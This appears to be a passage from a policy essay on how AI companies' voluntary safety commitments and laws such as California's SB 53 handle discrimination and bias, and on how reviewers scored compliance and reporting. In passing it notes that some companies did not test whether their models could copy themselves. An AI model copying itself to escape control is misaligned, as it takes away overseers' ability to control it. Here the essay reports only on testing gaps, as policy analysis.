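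Cohere made the opposite case in its framework, arguing that research on catastrophic risks was immature and that studies of biological risk didn't systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. It preferred to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". This was reasonable in February 2025, but OpenAI's announcement about Astra makes it harder to treat severe risks as speculative. Cohere's case for focusing on measurable risks is still a good argument for including discrimination, which companies can already measure.

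Existing law only partly justifies leaving discrimination out of company safety frameworks. Companies include cyberattacks and fraud in their frameworks even though both are already crimes. Discrimination law also tends to apply to the employer or landlord who makes the decision, and Cohere notes that its customers may have legal obligations not to discriminate. Those customers usually know much less than the developer about how the model was trained, and a single flaw in it can affect all of them.

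The narrow focus is therefore easier to defend for the promise to stop than for the rest of the Seoul text. Companies could have kept the discussion of fairness and bias in their public reports without setting any threshold, and nine of the sixteen original signatories had already promised the White House that they would include it.

### The harms that later laws cover

The focus on severe risks carried over into law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes thresholds for "catastrophic risk". In the definition METR quotes, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a chemical,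 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

California's minimum is far lower than OpenAI's minimum of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars, but it still excludes ordinary discrimination. A model that unfairly rejected 100,000 job applicants would not have killed or injured anyone or damaged property, and the rejections would not be a single incident.

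The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a slightly wider list. Its four "specified systemic risks" are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Discrimination is not one of them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to meet the Californian and European requirements. This framework included harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its voluntary framework a year earlier.

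## How outside assessors graded companies on societal harms

Nobody was officially responsible for checking compliance, so journalists and academics did it. On societal harms, they focused on the White House commitments, which contained more to check than the Seoul ones.

### The first anniversary

On 22 July 2024, MIT Technology Review published the first broad review, Melissa Heikkilä's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* She asked the seven original signatories how they had met each commitment. All but Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented.

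Heikkilä rated the companies "Very good" on the seventh commitment, which covers research into societal risks. She also called it easy to meet, which seems right because almost any research programme "advances" safety or privacy a little. She reported critics' view that safety research draws attention away from bias. If they are right, a company could earn a good grade on this commitment while drawing attention away from research on discrimination. Heikkilä also listed harms that the eight commitments omit, so the grades don't cover how companies handle them.

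According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarks, but less evidence of progress on public reporting, the commitment under which companies agreed to discuss fairness and bias. Merve Hickok, who teaches at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw some good practices in how companies treated their own products, but said they were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights.

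Two more critics spoke to the news site Transformer for its 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. One of them, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies for the website AI Lab Watch, said that most companies technically met most commitments but often did so weakly. His examples were about severe risks and security. Microsoft and Meta, for instance, did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company doesn't specifically test for this but does assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. With this reply, Meta more or less conceded the point, because it had promised to give self-replication significant attention.

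Grant Fergusson of EPIC thought companies had the "trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through, a complaint that applies to bias as much as to weapons. Even when a company claimed comprehensive red-teaming, he said, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what it had tested for.

The companies gave a more favourable account. In *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, Miller (2024) reported in November that they said they were working to fulfil the commitments and giving information to the government and the public.

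### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues used a count instead of overall verdicts. For each of the sixteen White House signatories, they looked for answers to their 30 questions in documents the company itself had released by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, research papers and policies. They did not use leaks, news reports or other people's tests. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

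Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement and attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. However, two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time.

The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. Companies automatically received credit for watermarking sound or images if their models don't produce them, and Palantir automatically received full marks for guarding model weights because it doesn't develop frontier models. Without the questions that gave automatic points, the average would be just under 50%.

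Companies' average scores on the three commitments that mention bias were 64% for public reporting, 55% for research on societal risks, and 35% for red-teaming. What we can learn about bias from these averages depends on what earned a point.

### What counted as research on societal risks

Wang and colleagues divided the seventh commitment into four questions. Across sixteen companies that makes 64 possible points, of which the companies earned 35.

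| Question | Companies with the point | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company empower its trust and safety teams? | 2 | An identifiable team with enough resources or authority |
| Does it advance AI safety research? | 12 | Research, or tools for safeguards and safety tests |
| Does it advance privacy? | 10 | Research, product features or policies that reduce privacy risks |
| Does it protect children? | 11 | Mostly partnerships against child sexual abuse material |

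The scoring produced a strange result for a commitment whose heading names bias and discrimination. It had no question on bias research, and Wang and colleagues did not count Adobe's work on AI fairness as safety research, so Adobe got no point for it. Scale AI got a point for a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

Companies could satisfy the privacy question fairly easily, without researching whether their models leak personal data. OpenAI earned its point with a page on how it limits personal information in training and in its models' answers, and Palantir earned its point with a series of writings on its approach to engineering.

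Meta earned the point on children by working with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct had the opposite effect. This kept the scoring consistent, but harmful conduct could not lower a score.

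Only Google and Inflection earned the point for trust and safety teams. Google's team reviews products before launch, and Inflection's can block malicious users. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee and Microsoft had a responsible AI council, but neither company earned the point. The scores on this item may partly reflect what companies call their teams.

A zero anywhere in the scheme means the researchers found no public evidence that met their standard. The company may still have done the work without publishing it.

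### Bias in the tests and reports

Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every subject on the White House list. A company had to cover them all to get this point, so the low score is weak evidence about bias testing in particular. Amazon described red-teaming for fairness and privacy but did not get the point because Wang and colleagues found no tests of self-replication or tool use. Google covered societal risks but not tool use.

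On public reporting, seven companies got the point for societal risks and five for safety evaluations. The second question was harder, so the difference doesn't show that companies were more open about bias than about weapons. To pass the safety question, a company had to report tests for severe dangers such as chemical or biological weapons, or for child safety. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published safety results but failed because those results didn't cover such dangers.

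The question on societal risks was also looser than the commitment it assessed. The researchers mention bias or discrimination in their reasons for only two of the seven companies, Anthropic and Cohere. Amazon passed with tests on hate speech, political misinformation and extremism. OpenAI passed with an assessment of weapons risks and of effects on different occupations, which is not really what the White House text means by "fairness and bias". The other three may well have reported on bias, but the researchers' reasons are too general to tell.

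Meta failed this question because the model card for Llama 3.3 covered cyberattacks, child safety and weapons but not fairness or bias. This looks like a clear breach of its promise to discuss these topics, but Meta could argue that the July scope clause didn't cover Llama 3.3 because the model was not more powerful than the industry's best at the time.

Five of the sixteen companies published the results of the adversarial tests they used to judge whether a model was fit to release. Fergusson's complaint about secret results therefore still applied to most signatories at the end of 2024.

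### Why "Very good" became 55%

The two reviews seem to disagree about research on societal risks, but Heikkilä graded only the companies that replied to her. In the later scoring, those six did much better than the rest:

- Google scored 100%.
- Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 75% each.
- Anthropic scored 50%.

These six companies averaged 75% (one scored 100%, four scored 75% and one scored 50%). The other ten averaged 42.5%, which lowers the average for all sixteen to 55%. So most of the gap comes from which companies each review covered. A score of 75% on an easy commitment is roughly compatible with "Very good".

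The same explanation doesn't work for public reporting, where the six companies averaged 81%. That was higher than their average on societal research, although Heikkilä had found less progress on reporting. The difference probably comes from the questions. Four of the seven cover whether a company describes its models' capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and unsuitable uses, which most companies do anyway for their customers. All sixteen companies passed the question on capabilities.

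Neither review measured how biased the companies' models were. Heikkilä relied on what companies told her. Wang and colleagues relied on what companies had published, but they rejected some of the companies' claims. For example, Meta had counted its public documents as sharing information with other companies, but the researchers required something beyond public disclosure.

### How much companies research bias

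Three studies from 2025 come closer to measuring how much work is done on bias and privacy, or how openly companies report it. None tests whether companies met the White House or Seoul commitments.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All five companies had made the White House commitments in July 2023 (DeepMind as part of Google). A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of eight categories, including "ethics and bias".

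Strauss and colleagues found that companies' attention to bias had declined while their work on alignment and on testing models before release had grown. They say that only academic researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias, which is probably too strong. Each paper could have only one label, so a new test for bias might be labeled "testing and evaluation". Their sample also leaves out Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards (reports on a released model), which may contain bias tests. Companies may also be withholding more of their research.

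Even so, the finding gives some support to the critics in Heikkilä's review. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, against 12% of the universities', but little of the companies' safety research was on bias. This doesn't show that other safety research displaced work on bias, since a company could have cut that work for unrelated reasons.

After adjusting for shared authorship, a separate keyword search found only five corporate papers that mentioned hiring, recruiting, advertising or marketing. Hiring is one of the most obvious areas where a biased model can do harm.

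The study is less informative about privacy because it groups privacy with security, in a category that also includes defending models against attackers and preventing the theft of model weights.

The companies had promised to "prioritize" research on societal risks, including bias. A decline in bias research therefore looks bad for them, though a company could reply that it prioritized other societal risks.

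### How much companies report about it

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores thirteen developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle.

Some of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that new questions were added and several others were made harder. Scores also reflect effort, because companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Seven did so this time, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, while Stanford CRFM prepared Anthropic's, according to its *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The overall average also covers far more than bias and privacy, so it is weak evidence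 about either.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) read what developers had published with 186 model releases. They scored the detail from 0 to 3 on each of seven subjects, treating bias and privacy separately. A score of 0 means the developer reported nothing, and 1 means a vague mention, such as a statement that the model can be biased. A score of 2 means concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 means enough detail to understand the test.

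These are the average scores for some of the developers:

| Developer | Commitments signed | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Both | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Cohere | Both | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| Meta | Both | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI | Both | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| Anthropic | Both | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| Stability | White House only | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Seoul only | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | Seoul only | 0.27 | 0.00 |
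| Technology Innovation Institute | Seoul only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | Neither | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The three developers that signed only the Seoul commitments, and so never promised to discuss bias in their reports, wrote almost nothing about it. The table doesn't support crediting the White House commitments for the difference, because Stability signed them and scored zero on bias, while DeepSeek signed neither set and did better than Stability on both subjects. The averages also include models that companies released before July 2023.

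The average score for bias, weighted by the number of models in each quarter, fell from about 0.9 in the year from July 2023 to about 0.4 the following year. It then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, though that quarter included only eleven models.

The mix of developers changes from quarter to quarter, so overall reporting could fall without any company reporting less. But Reuel and colleagues also compared releases from the same company and found similar declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. All three companies had promised to discuss fairness and bias in their reports on significant new models.

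Outside researchers reported in much more detail than developers, averaging 2.64 across the seven subjects against 0.77. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because Reuel and colleagues searched for outside work that was specifically about these subjects. They also scored only how much detail a report gave, so a company could get a 3 for a clear account of a poor test or a very biased model.

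In September 2025, researchers anonymously interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits to find out why developers reported so little. One person at a company said that bias was not a priority and that "given the current political climate" it was "something we downplay". This fits a prediction, made before Trump returned to office, that bias would matter less under his administration. But politics can't be the whole explanation, because the average score for bias had already dropped to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, before the election.

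Another interviewee gave more practical reasons, saying that bias depends heavily on context and that there were no evaluations for it. This interviewee said companies worry more about toxic output because it can damage their reputation. The person who mentioned the political climate also said that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".
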